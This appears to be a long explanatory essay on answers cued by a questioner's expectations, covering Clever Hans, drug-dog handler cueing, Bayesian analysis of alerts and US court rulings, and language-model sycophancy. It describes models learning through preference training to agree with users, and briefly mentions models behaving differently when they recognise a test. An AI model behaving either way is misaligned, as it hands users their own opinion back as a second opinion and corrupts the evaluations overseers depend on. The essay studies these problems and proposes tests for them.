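# Certifying answers that reflect what the user expects: detection dogs, AI systems and the law

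## What a cued answer is, from Clever Hans to language models

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed, in 1904, to be able to count, read German and add fractions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse could do none of these things and was responding to small movements that its questioners unknowingly made when the right answer came up. Psychologists still use the horse's name for the general problem that an animal, a person or a machine can give the expected answer by picking up on what the questioner expects, and so appear to know the subject itself.

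The problem matters wherever somebody acts on such an answer. A police officer searches a car because a dog sat down beside it, and a doctor or lawyer relies on an AI system's reply. The dog and the AI system are both assistants, in that a person relies on their judgment to make a decision. That person needs some assurance that the judgment is about the car or the patient and does not just repeat the person's own opinion. The usual assurance is certification, an organization's formal statement that the assistant has passed a defined test.

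### What Pfungst varied

Hans was a horse owned by a Mr von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, who showed him every day free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot and moving his head. When asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped 9 and then 10, for nine-tenths. A commission that included a circus manager looked for tricks in September 1904 and found none. Pfungst's 1907 book *Clever Hans* reports the tests that followed, from 13 October to 29 November 1904.

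Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He held up cards with numerals that only the horse could see, and Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner had also seen the card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so fatigue or unwillingness could not explain the failures.

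He then varied whether the horse could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the man, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In an earlier test with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which implied that Hans needed no visual signal and would have made a failure of the blinders look like ability. Hans also answered accurately up to three and a half metres from the questioner and always wrongly beyond four and a half.

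Hans responded to small movements by the questioner. He began to tap when the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and he stopped when the questioner's head jerked up a little at the expected number. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He told the horse to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times.

Hans was therefore only as accurate as his questioner. Pfungst repeats a newspaper story in which Hans gave the wrong day of the week, a bystander objected, and von Osten agreed that it was Friday, not Thursday. When asked again, Hans promptly gave Friday. A cued answer is right about as often as the person giving the cue, so a long run of correct answers to a well-informed questioner is very weak evidence of the assistant's own accuracy. A sincere questioner can still be misled. Von Osten was so surprised when the blinder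 tests failed that he flew into a rage at the horse, and by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as before.

Pfungst had great trouble suppressing his own signals, even after he knew what they were. As he waited for the number, he felt tension grow in the muscles of his head and neck, and when the number came, the tension released and his head rose. If he silently repeated "10, 10, 10" and so lost track of the tenth tap, Hans went on to 13. To remove the signal reliably, he would have had to stop expecting the answer. Later, in the laboratory, he took the horse's part and tapped with his hand while 25 people, who did not know the purpose, thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of movement, seldom as large as a millimetre, and very few noticed it. In related tests, people he had told about such movements found them very hard to suppress. Telling people to "give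 no cues" is therefore a weak safeguard.

### How a detection dog team works

A detection dog works with a handler, who directs it and reports whether it has found anything. *Behavioral and Cognitive Factors That Affect the Success of Scent Detection Dogs*, a review of the research, divides the dog's task into four steps: search an area, locate the target odour, follow it to its source, and alert there without alerting to anything else. The handler watches for a change of behaviour, such as a sudden turn of the head or closer sniffing, and then for the trained final response. *Final Response*, an entry in the lexicon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers passive responses such as sitting or staring and active ones such as barking or scratching. The handler then reports the alert. In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior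 and Performance*, an experiment by DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), handlers did this by raising a hand and saying "alert".

According to an older glossary on the NIST website, agencies have used "alert" for anything from a change of behaviour to a final response, so two reports that a dog alerted may describe different events. The AAFS Standards Board's *Crime Scene/Death Investigation* (2017), a glossary that forensic scientists drew up to settle such terms, defines an alert as a characteristic change in behaviour in response to a trained odour, "as interpreted by the canine handler". An alert therefore depends on the handler's interpretation as well as the dog's behaviour. A false alert is one where no target odour is present, and either the dog or the handler can be at fault.

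Misses can also have two causes, since a dog may fail to detect the target or may detect it without giving the trained response. In *Using Sniffing Behavior to Differentiate True Negative from False Negative Responses*, Concha, Mills and colleagues (2014) filmed ten dogs working round a carousel of eight samples and measured how long each dog's nose stayed over each sample. The dogs spent about 0.27 seconds on blank samples that they correctly passed by, and about 0.41 seconds on target samples at which they failed to sit, as they had been trained to do. In some of those misses, the dog seems to have noticed something but not given the trained response. A handler who looked only for the sit would not have seen that the dog had noticed anything.

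*Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) describes dog and handler as one coupled system, in which the handler interprets the dog and manages the search. An expectation can enter such a system by three routes.

One source of cued answers is a signal from handler to dog, as with Hans. *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, a trainer's account in the IAABC Foundation Journal, describes a handler who walks briskly past the first few objects, stops near the one he has in mind, turns his shoulders and toes towards it, shortens the leash and waits. Some trainers teach a dog to lie down by moving food towards the ground. If lying down is also the dog's final response, a handler who kneels with a closed hand can produce a false alert with no odour present. Dogs cannot simply learn to ignore their handlers, because they have to take direction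 about where to search, and the same gestures serve as both commands and cues.

The handler can also misread a dog that received no signal. For example, a dog may linger at a bag because it once held food, and a handler who expects drugs may mistake this for the start of an alert and report one. DeChant and colleagues distinguish this error from the previous one. They point out that an influential 2011 experiment on handlers' beliefs recorded the alerts that handlers reported but did not directly observe the dogs' behavior.

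Last, a handler's expectations can change the search itself. A handler who expects to find something may go back over the same spot, and one who expects nothing may move on too soon. DeChant and colleagues had 59 teams search three areas, the third of which was blank. They told about half the handlers that there were exactly two hidden targets and that one room was empty. Among the amateur "sport" teams, those without this information searched the blank area about 69 seconds longer, and their dogs looked back at them more often. The two groups did not differ in false alerts in this experiment, though a longer search gives both handler and dog more chances to make a mistake.

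The distinction matters because blocking one route can leave the others open. A dog that works off the leash, out of sight of its handler, receives few signals, but the handler can still misread it. In the carousel experiment, the handler stood behind a one-way window so that the dog could not see him. He also did not know where the target was, so he had no reason to expect it in any particular place.

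### How a language model learns to agree

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text. Its developers start with a very large body of writing and adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions helpfully, so the developers train it further. In one common method, people read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers higher scores.

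Suppose a rater believes a certain tax deduction is allowed and says so in the question. One answer agrees, and the other explains that the deduction ended last year. If the rater does not check, the answer that agrees will often look more accurate, and it is more pleasant to read. The rater's choice is recorded without the reason for it. Over many thousands of comparisons, training can strengthen even a slight preference for agreement. The result is sycophancy, a tendency of the model to shift its answer towards what the user believes or wants. Hans learned in much the same way, because the questioner gave him bread and carrots for answers that the questioner took to be right. Where developers can check answers automatically, as when a piece of code must pass a set of tests, agreeing with the user is not rewarded, so the pressure towards sycophancy depends on how the model was trained and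 on what.

Machine-learning researchers call the wider problem shortcut learning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of that research, illustrates it with a program trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in them, so the program learns to rely on the background and fails on a landbird in front of a lake. The training specified only which labels were correct, not how to solve the task. Sycophancy is a shortcut in which a model relies on the user's opinion, much as the program relies on the background.

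The three routes have rough counterparts here. The wording of a question can signal the answer the user hopes for. A user can read a hedged reply as a yes. A user can also keep rephrasing the question or supplying other documents until they get the answer they hoped for.

### What counts as a cue

A cue is a signal of the expected or wanted answer that carries no evidence about the fact in question. To make this exact, let F be the fact, let E be everything bearing on F that the person relying on the answer already has and will weigh, and let C be the signal. C is a cue if it indicates which answer somebody expects or wants and

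P(F | E, C) = P(F | E),

that is, if learning C leaves the probability of F where it was. An answer is cued if it depends partly on C: had the signal been different and the case the same, the answer, or the chance of getting that answer, would have been different too.

Relevant information changes the probability of F. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system whether a contract allows her client to withdraw. If she adds that the client hopes so, she has given a cue. If she adds that the parties amended the clause in March, she has given a relevant fact, and a good answer would take it into account. Certification should therefore test whether an assistant's answer changes when the case changes and stays the same when only the user's wish changes.

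A harder example is a doctor who types in a patient's symptoms and adds that she suspects a blood clot in the lung. She has examined the patient and may have noticed things she did not type, so her suspicion is evidence for anyone who has only her notes. It gives the doctor herself no new information, because her E already contains everything that made her suspicious. If the model's answer shifts towards a clot because she mentioned one, she gets her own opinion back and may well count it as a second opinion.

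The same sentence can therefore be a cue for one person and evidence for another. A hospital that used the model to sort patients by urgency, with no other access to the doctor's judgment, might reasonably want her suspicion to count. Similarly, the survey of shortcut learning notes that the background in its bird pictures would be the relevant feature if the task were to classify the birds by habitat. A doctor who wants an independent check does better to type in the findings that made her suspicious and leave out her conclusion, at least the first time she asks. The drawback is that this also leaves out which condition she most needs ruled out. Her suspicion can properly affect which conditions the answer discusses, but for her purposes it should not affect how probable the answer makes them.

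A police handler who has heard an informant's tip that a car contains drugs will expect the dog to alert. If the dog alerts because of that expectation, the alert adds no evidence beyond the tip, but a judge who reads about both in the same warrant application will count them as two separate grounds.

### The user's expectation and the evaluator's

The doctor and the handler are users whose expectations distort the answers they get. The people who run a test also have expectations, which distort the evidence behind the certificate. Pfungst gave Hans 14 dates and asked for the day of the week of each. The questioner did not know the answers, but Hans got four right. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the days for those four dates. Pfungst concluded that nobody present at such a test should know the answers.

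He was asking for what is now called a double-blind test. In a single-blind test the team does not know the right answer but the assessor does, and may give it away by glancing or drifting towards the hiding place. The trainer in the IAABC Foundation Journal describes a practical double-blind arrangement in which a colleague hides the odour, draws a map, seals it in an envelope and leaves. Nobody opens the envelope until the handler has recorded the alerts. With a language model, the phrasing of a test question can give away the answer the evaluator expects. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

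A cue from a user makes one answer unreliable, while a cue from an evaluator inflates a score that people will later rely on for thousands of answers. Removing one kind of cue does not remove the other. A detection dog team, for example, can pass a perfectly blind test and then work at a roadside where the handler has just heard a tip.

### What the law asks of an answer

How good an answer has to be depends on how it will be used. In the United States, the lowest of the three thresholds that matter here is the one for a search. Police generally need probable cause to search a car or to get a warrant for a house. Courts describe probable cause as a fair probability, given all the circumstances, that police will find evidence of a crime. Courts have declined to set a percentage, and they do not require the suspicion to be more likely true than false. A dog's alert can be enough by itself,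 though the defendant may dispute the dog's reliability.

At trial, the judge decides separately whether the jury may hear the evidence. The basic requirement is only that the evidence have some tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. For expert testimony, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires the party offering it to show that, more likely than not, it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The judge assesses the method, and can therefore exclude an answer that happens to be correct.

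The standard is highest for proof in court. In a civil suit the claimant must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. These standards apply to the evidence taken together, so no single alert or AI output has to meet them alone. How much the prosecution needs an alert depends on what the search found. If police open the boot and find heroin, the prosecution can rely on the heroin and hardly needs the alert. If they find only a bag of cash, the alert is unconfirmed. It may have been false, or the dog may have smelled residual odour from drugs that were no longer there. A prosecutor who offers that alert as evidence that the cash came from drugs is asking the court to trust the dog and its handler without a drug find to confirm the alert.

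## How to calculate the weight of a cued answer

An alert is useful to a court or a police officer only if it should change their estimate of the probability that drugs are present. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of that change and shows how much smaller it is when the team is responding partly to a cue.

### Hit rates, false alerts and predictive value

A dog team's hit rate is the share of targets on which it alerts, and its false alert rate is the share of blanks (places with no target) on which it alerts. The base rate is the share of searched places that contain a target. The predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on all three rates.

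People often mistake the hit rate for the predictive value. In *Probable Cause on a Leash*, Phipps (2014) imagines a dog that alerts on 95% of cars with drugs and 6% of cars without. If 2% of 100,000 cars contain drugs, the dog alerts correctly on 1,900 and falsely on 5,880, so only 24% of its alerts are correct. At a real roadblock that Phipps describes, dogs sniffed about 1,450 cars and alerted on 28, and police arrested one person for possessing drugs that the dogs were trained to detect. Even if the other 27 alerts were all false, the dogs falsely alerted on fewer than 2% of the cars, but nearly every search was fruitless.

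The predictive value is the figure that matters for a search, because probable cause concerns whether the search will find evidence. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, submitted to the Supreme Court in a drug-dog case, makes this argument. Courts sometimes call the predictive value "accuracy". In *United States of America v. Tommy Collier* (2024), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a dog named Raptor that had alerted 73 times in 158 deployments. Police found drugs after 71 of those alerts, which the court called an accuracy rate of 97%. Nobody can calculate Raptor's hit rate or false alert rate without knowing whether drugs were present in the other 85 deployments.

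### Bayes' rule with and without a cue

The likelihood ratio measures what the alert itself contributes. It is the hit rate divided by the false alert rate, or how many times more probable an alert is when a target is present than when none is. Writing F for the presence of the target and A for an alert, Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(F | A) / P(not F | A) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(A | F) / P(A | not F)].

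The odds after the alert equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In this invented example, a team working without a cue alerts on 90% of targets and 10% of blanks. These figures match the pass marks in an American standard for explosives dogs. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 9. If 10% of cars contain drugs, the odds that a car contains them are 1 to 9 before an alert and 1 to 1 after it, which is a 50% chance. Out of 1,000 cars, the team would alert on 90 of the 100 with drugs and 90 of the 900 without.

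Now suppose the handler expects a find, and the team alerts more readily on everything, at 95% of targets and 40% of blanks. In the same 1,000 cars it finds five more loads of drugs, but its false alerts rise from 90 to 360. The ratio falls to about 2.4, and a car that draws an alert now has only about a 21% chance of containing drugs. Anyone who counted only the finds would think the team had improved.

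When false alerts are rare, even a small increase in them sharply lowers the ratio. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, modelled fingerprint examiners, who report a match when two prints look similar enough, using data from a large test of examiners. At the threshold used in that test, a reported match was about 500 times more probable for prints from the same finger than for prints from different fingers. A slightly lower threshold would halve the ratio to about 250. At a lower threshold still, examiners would report a match for 88% of same-finger pairs and 2.2% of different-finger pairs, a ratio of about 39. These figures depend on his assumption that similarity follows two overlapping bell curves, but the direction of the effect does not depend on exactly where the curves lie. The examiner might not notice the shift in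 threshold, and a court would have no way to detect it.

Phipps's calculation leaves this effect out. Phipps suggests that a marijuana-leaf sticker on a windscreen might raise the probability of drugs in that car from 2% to 10%, and that an alert would then be correct 64% of the time. That figure is right only if the sticker doesn't affect the team. If it led the handler to expect drugs and the false alert rate rose from 6% to 40%, as in the invented example, an alert would be correct only 21% of the time, which is less reliable than an alert on a car chosen at random.

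### Counting the same suspicion twice

A handler's expectation usually rests on some evidence. Suppose the officer handling the dog has noticed that the driver is nervous and has an implausible story, which justifiably raises the probability of drugs from 10% to 30%. The court hears this evidence and then hears that the dog alerted. If the court uses the uncued ratio of 9 for the alert, it will conclude that the probability of drugs was 79%. Using the cued ratio of 2.4 lowers that probability to 50%. A dog that alerts whenever the officer is suspicious would have alerted on this car with or without drugs, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 30%.

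These differences could decide a case. Phipps cites a survey that asked 166 federal judges to express probable cause as a percentage. Most answers fell between 30% and 60%, and the average was about 45%. A judge who used that average as the threshold would allow the search at 79% or 50% but not at 30%.

The mistake is to multiply two ratios that do not belong together. With S for the officer's reasons for suspicion, the combined weight of the reasons and the alert is

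[P(S | F) / P(S | not F)] × [P(A | F, S) / P(A | not F, S)].

The second factor is the alert's ratio in cases where the officer had those reasons. A court may use the team's ordinary ratio instead only if the officer's suspicion does not change how often the team alerts to cars with drugs or how often it alerts to cars without them. The statistical term for this is conditional independence.

Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, describes the same error in forensic laboratories. For example, an analyst who cannot decide whether two fingerprints match hears that the suspect has confessed and reports a match. The jury then counts the confession twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint. In the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan wrongly convicted of rape and excluded by later DNA testing, the victim's identification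 and the original DNA result may each have influenced the other. The DNA analyst knew that the victim had identified Sutton, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified.

A common remedy for weak alerts is to require additional evidence, but this also risks double counting. Myers (2006), in *Detector Dogs and Probable Cause*, uses Bayes' rule to argue that even a well-trained dog's alert cannot establish probable cause without such evidence. The Eighth Circuit likewise says in *Collier* that an alert from a dog with a poor record can suffice when other circumstances also point to drugs. Combining the two works if the alert is independent of those circumstances. If the circumstances led the handler to expect a find, they reduce the weight of the alert. Bambauer (2013), in *Defending the Dog*, favours drug dogs because their errors should fall more evenly across the population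 than officers' errors do. She accepts that this advantage depends on independence, and that if dogs pick up their handlers' expectations, their alerts "are not independent from the human hunches".

Someone using a chatbot can count their own opinion twice. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world, when the chatbot picks them to fit the user's guess. The user becomes steadily more certain of the guess, though it is no more likely to be right than it was at the start.

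In one experiment, 557 people had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot showed the participant another sequence. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 14.1% when the sequences were chosen to contradict their guesses and 5.9% when they used an unmodified OpenAI model. People therefore did best when the examples were chosen without regard to their guesses. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions did.

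### Answers that contradict the expectation

A team's silence is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio equal to the share of targets the team misses divided by the share of blanks it correctly passes. For the invented team without a cue, this is 10% divided by 90%, or 1/9. When the handler expects a find, it is 5% divided by 60%, or 1/12. Starting from the officer's 30%, silence lowers the probability of drugs to about 4.5% without the cue and about 3.4% with it. A cue towards "yes" therefore makes silence stronger evidence that there are no drugs, even though it makes an alert weaker evidence that there are.

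Thompson's fingerprint model behaves in the same way. In it, examiners report that two prints come from different fingers when the similarity falls below a second, lower threshold. With his parameters, this report is about 13 times more probable for prints from different fingers than for prints from the same one. If incriminating information led examiners to lower that threshold from 1.21 to 0.5 on the model's scale, the ratio would rise to about 28.

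How much weight a "no" gains depends on how the cue works. In the invented example, the cue turns half of the misses into alerts but only a third of the correct silences, so the remaining silences are more often correct. Suppose instead that the dog copied a suspicious handler in half of all searches, regardless of what it smelled. Half of the misses and half of the correct silences would then become alerts. An alert would still lose much of its weight, but silence would keep its original ratio of 1/9, so a "no" would be as informative as before.

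A doctor can use the same reasoning. If she tells a language model that she suspects a blood clot and it replies that a clot is unlikely, its tendency to agree with her cannot explain the reply, so she has more reason to take the reply seriously than if it had agreed. If she had said that she hoped to rule a clot out, the same reply would be less informative, because that tendency could explain it.

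### Accuracy and independence

A team can be right very often and still add no information, as Clever Hans did when his questioner knew the answer. Suppose an experienced handler brings out the dog only when she is suspicious, and 90% of the cars she suspects contain drugs. If the dog always alerts when she is suspicious, 90% of its alerts will be correct, but she will know no more after an alert than before it. The uncued team in the invented example is correct in only half of its alerts, but each alert raises the probability of drugs from the base rate of 10% to 50%. Raptor's record of 71 finds in 73 alerts is consistent with either a dog that is very good at smelling drugs or a handler who is very good at judging drivers.

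*The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) quotes a similar example from the psychologist Jeff Kukucka. Somebody with no training in fingerprints could achieve respectable accuracy by learning the DNA result first and repeating it, but nobody would call that person a fingerprint expert. A court that already has the DNA result gains nothing from the fingerprint report, however often such reports are correct.

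Some forensic scientists reply that examiners should use whatever helps them reach the right answer. Thompson's 2023 article gives this view limited support. He modelled a court that relies on one eyewitness and one fingerprint examiner, and counted a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. When 90% of suspects were guilty, lower thresholds for declaring a match gave better results overall. But moving from the strictest thresholds to the loosest raised the share of innocent suspects convicted from 0.6% to 8.1%. To adjust their thresholds to the case, examiners would also have to know how strong the other evidence was, and they usually hear about it only from police and prosecutors.

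To separate accuracy from independence, a test must vary two things separately: whether the target is present and whether the handler expects it. In ordinary police work the two tend to go together, because handlers are more often suspicious of cars that do contain drugs. For the invented team, a full test would give these alert rates:

| | Handler expects a find | Handler has no expectation |
|---|---|---|
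| Target present | 95% | 90% |
| No target | 40% | 10% |

The difference between the rows shows how much the team responds to the odour, and the difference between the columns shows how much it responds to the handler's expectation. If the dog responded only to that expectation, the two rows would be identical. A blind test in which the handler has no expectation measures only the right-hand column. The invented team would pass that test with a ratio of 9, but its ratio at the roadside would be 2.4.

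The same design works for a language model. In a paired-prompt test, an evaluator gives the model the same facts twice and changes only the answer that the user seems to want. A model that always gave the same answer would pass, so the facts must vary too. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, adds a comparison because a user's opinion can be evidence. The model gives a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the user's own. *BASIL* then measures whether adding the opinion moves the model's answer further from what Bayes' rule requires, so that a model is not penalised merely for changing its answer.

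## The view that passing a controlled test is enough

The simplest approach to certification is to trust an assistant that has passed a properly controlled test until someone gives a good reason to doubt it. A court that takes this approach does not require evidence of how the assistant has performed in real use. The leading authority for it is the United States Supreme Court's *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a unanimous opinion about a German shepherd named Aldo.

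### Aldo and the two stops

On 24 June 2006 William Wheetley, a dog handler in the sheriff's office of Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing rapidly, and he had an open can of beer in the cup holder. He refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked his dog, Aldo, round it, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle.

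Aldo's training covered methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy. Wheetley found none of these, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, a bottle of hydrochloric acid, antifreeze and iodine crystals, all ingredients for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly cooked the drug at home and could not go more than a few days without it. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest. Wheetley attributed both alerts to residual odour, which Harris had probably transferred to the handle.

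Aldo's certificate had expired the year before the first stop. A private company, Drug Beat, had issued it in 2004 for one year, though Florida law did not require one. It did not cover Wheetley, who trained with a different dog in 2004 and was paired with Aldo in 2005. The State relied mainly on Aldo's training, which consisted of a 120-hour course with his earlier handler, a 40-hour refresher with Wheetley, and four hours of exercises a week. The training logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs and earned the higher of two possible grades every day. On patrol, Wheetley recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for Harris, largely because of the lack of full patrol records, and the US Supreme Court reversed its decision.

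### The sniff and the search that follows it

Wheetley did not need grounds to suspect drugs before he walked Aldo round the truck. In *United States v. Place* (1983), a case about airport luggage, the Supreme Court had decided that a sniff by a trained dog was not a "search" in the constitutional sense, because it disclosed only whether narcotics were present. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to the outside of a car during a lawful traffic stop. Neither case tested whether a sniff reveals only the presence or absence of narcotics. The Court assumed this in *Place* and the defendant conceded it in *Caballes*, according to a page on *Florida v. Harris* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group.

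Justice David Souter dissented in *Caballes*, calling the infallible dog a creature of legal fiction. He argued that because dogs make mistakes, a sniff is the first step in a process that may expose private details of a person's life without revealing contraband. The majority disagreed, so police can still use a dog without suspicion. An alert then lets them search the car, and *Harris* concerned how the State must show that the alert is reliable enough to justify that search.

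### The argument for the presumption

The Supreme Court began with the legal standard, under which judges are supposed to assess probable cause practically, from all the circumstances together. In a 1983 case about informants' tips, the Court had abandoned a set of fixed requirements because a tip that is weak on one point may be strong on another. A rule that no alert counts without a complete field record would bring such requirements back for dogs. It would also exclude alerts by new dogs, which have no field record yet.

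The Court added that field records are poor evidence of a dog's reliability. If a dog fails to alert to a car that contains drugs, the officer usually does not search it, and nobody learns of the miss. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may have been too well hidden or present in too small a quantity to find, or the dog may have smelled residual odour. The opinion quotes a police-dog manual in which four skiers smoke marijuana in a car park before going up the mountain, and a dog alerts to their car five minutes later. The car contains no drugs, so a field log would list an unconfirmed alert, even though the dog did what its trainers taught it to do.

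A controlled test has neither problem, because its designers know where the drugs are. The Court therefore held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a judge may presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause. A judge may presume the same if the dog has recently succeeded in a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs, which is how Aldo qualified without a valid certificate. The Court added that police have their own reasons to want accurate dogs, since fruitless searches waste time and put officers at risk.

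The defence can rebut the presumption by arguing that the test was too lax or its methods faulty, calling its own experts, or questioning the handler about the dog's results in training and on patrol. It may also accept that the dog is generally reliable but challenge the particular alert, for example by showing that the officer cued the dog, "consciously or not", or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. The judge weighs the evidence on both sides if the defence contests the State's proof, and otherwise should find probable cause.

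Harris lost under this scheme because his lawyer did not challenge Aldo's training in the trial court and relied instead on the two searches that found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. The Court replied that a methamphetamine user's door handle may well smell of methamphetamine, and that judges do not assess probable cause by what a search later finds.

### What Aldo's exercises measured

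The Court's criticism of field records is sound. Raptor's records, for example, could not show how often he missed drugs. A presumption also spares judges from re-examining the science of scent detection in every traffic-stop case. But knowing where the drugs are protects a test against scoring errors, not against cues, and it may introduce cues if the handler knows the locations.

Wheetley knew where the drugs were in the weekly exercises because he hid them himself. He left other cars or buildings blank, then checked whether Aldo alerted in the right places. Clever Hans was right 98% of the time under similar conditions. The invented team described earlier would also do well, because its handler would expect drugs at every target and none at the blanks. The team would alert at 95% of the targets and at most about 10% of the blanks, a likelihood ratio of at least 9.5. The same team's ratio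 is 2.4 when its handler expects drugs in every car. Aldo may have been an excellent detector, but a dog that was good at reading Wheetley could also have produced a perfect log in these exercises.

Harris's lawyers asked the Supreme Court whether Aldo's training had included enough blind testing. The justices declined to consider the question because nobody had raised it in the trial court. In *Harris*, the Court therefore did not rule that a test is good enough when the handler knows the answers. The defence still has to notice the problem and object in time.

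To do that, the defence needs the records. In *State v. Pendleton* (2026), the Idaho Supreme Court notes that in 2023, at an earlier stage of the same case, it upheld an order requiring the State to hand over material about a drug dog's past performance. Without such an order, a defendant can cross-examine the handler but has little to ask him about. The handler also cannot admit to cueing his dog if he did it unconsciously.

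The presumption also leaves out the base rate, which is needed to calculate the predictive value of an alert from test results. Suppose a team just meets the pass marks mentioned earlier, alerting to 90% of targets and 10% of blanks. For 45% of its alerts to be correct, the average figure that federal judges gave for probable cause, at least about 8% of the cars it sniffed would have to contain drugs. With the cued ratio of 2.4, the share would have to be about 26%. The Court would answer that it has never reduced probable cause to a percentage, and that a search may also find other evidence of a drug crime, as it did in Harris's truck. Both points weaken the objection, but a judge who presumes probable cause from a certificate is still assuming something about how common drugs are among the cars the dog sniffs.

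The remark about police incentives has a similar weakness. Police departments want dogs that find drugs, but a department that counted only finds would prefer the cued team in the invented example to the uncued one. Drivers would bear much of the harm from the cued team's extra false alerts.

### Who decides that a dog has alerted

A certificate is useful in court only if the dog alerted. The handler first decides at the roadside whether it did, and a judge decides again if the driver contests the search, as in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ostertag* (2026). A Wyoming trooper, Andres Martinez, brought a dog named Becky to a car that a colleague had stopped for failing to signal a turn. Becky sniffed from the roadside, ran back and forth along the passenger side, jumped up repeatedly with her paws on the car, and then sat still with her attention fixed on it. Martinez reported an alert.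 The officers searched the car and found a pistol with its serial number obliterated. Its owner, George Ostertag, had a felony conviction and could not lawfully possess a gun.

The timing mattered because Becky's paws on the car may have turned the sniff into a search, which would have required probable cause beforehand. The trial judge heard five days of testimony and accepted that Becky might show an alert by a head snap, closed-mouth breathing, a change of posture or ear position, or "bracketing" (moving back and forth to narrow down the source of a smell). Martinez suggested that jumping might be another sign, but the judge refused to rely on this because Martinez had also said it could be ordinary exploration. The judge then watched the video and concluded that Becky had shown head snaps, bracketing and a focused stare before she touched the car.

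The Tenth Circuit treated this as a finding of fact, which an appeal court overturns only for clear error. Ostertag interpreted the footage differently, but the appeal judges would not reweigh the evidence. In practice, the trial judge's finding on whether the dog alerted is therefore final.

Other courts also accept behaviour short of a trained final response. In a 2026 case about a dog named Badi, the Fifth Circuit considered a distinction between an "indication", the trained response, and an "alert", an instinctive change of behaviour. The defendant argued that an alert in this sense could not establish probable cause by itself. The judges replied that they had never ruled out such alerts as a basis for probable cause, and that the law does not require dogs to follow a fixed code of signals. Idaho courts accept a "general alert" made up of breathing, posture and movement, and treat the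 handler's testimony as important in proving it.

This flexibility weakens the argument for the presumption. If the certifying body counted only sits and stares as alerts, its false alert rate covers only those behaviours. Dogs may snap their heads round at many smells, so a court that accepts a head snap as an alert is using a lower threshold than the test did. Thompson's fingerprint model showed that a lower threshold can greatly reduce the weight of a positive answer. On appeal Ostertag did not dispute Becky's reliability, so the Tenth Circuit did not have to ask which behaviours her tests had counted.

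A handler who expects an alert may report one that never happened, and a judge who watches video of the dog can catch this. Video is less useful for detecting a signal from the handler to the dog, which may be a movement of a millimetre or happen off camera. The judge also watches the footage knowing that the handler reported an alert and that the officers found a gun, and may see an alert in behaviour that would otherwise look ambiguous.

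*Ostertag* also shows how far the courts have moved from the original justification for the sniff in *Place*, which was that it was harmless because it revealed only contraband. The trial judge found that illegal marijuana smells identical to some kinds of hemp, which Congress legalised in 2018, so Becky could respond to a lawful product. The Tenth Circuit answered that a sniff reveals only an odour, and that officers must take further steps to learn its source and purpose. On this reasoning, the sniff is harmless because it reveals so little. A certificate can establish that a dog recognises the smell of marijuana, but how often that smell indicates a crime depends on what people may lawfully carry.

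### Whether the presumption extends to software

In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, Rich (2016) makes the best-developed argument for treating software like a drug dog. An automated suspicion algorithm is a program that learns from past cases which combinations of facts are associated with crime and picks out people or situations that fit. Rich argues that its output alone should not justify a search, so courts must find a way to weigh it with the other circumstances. He compares the algorithm with a police profile, an informant and a drug dog.

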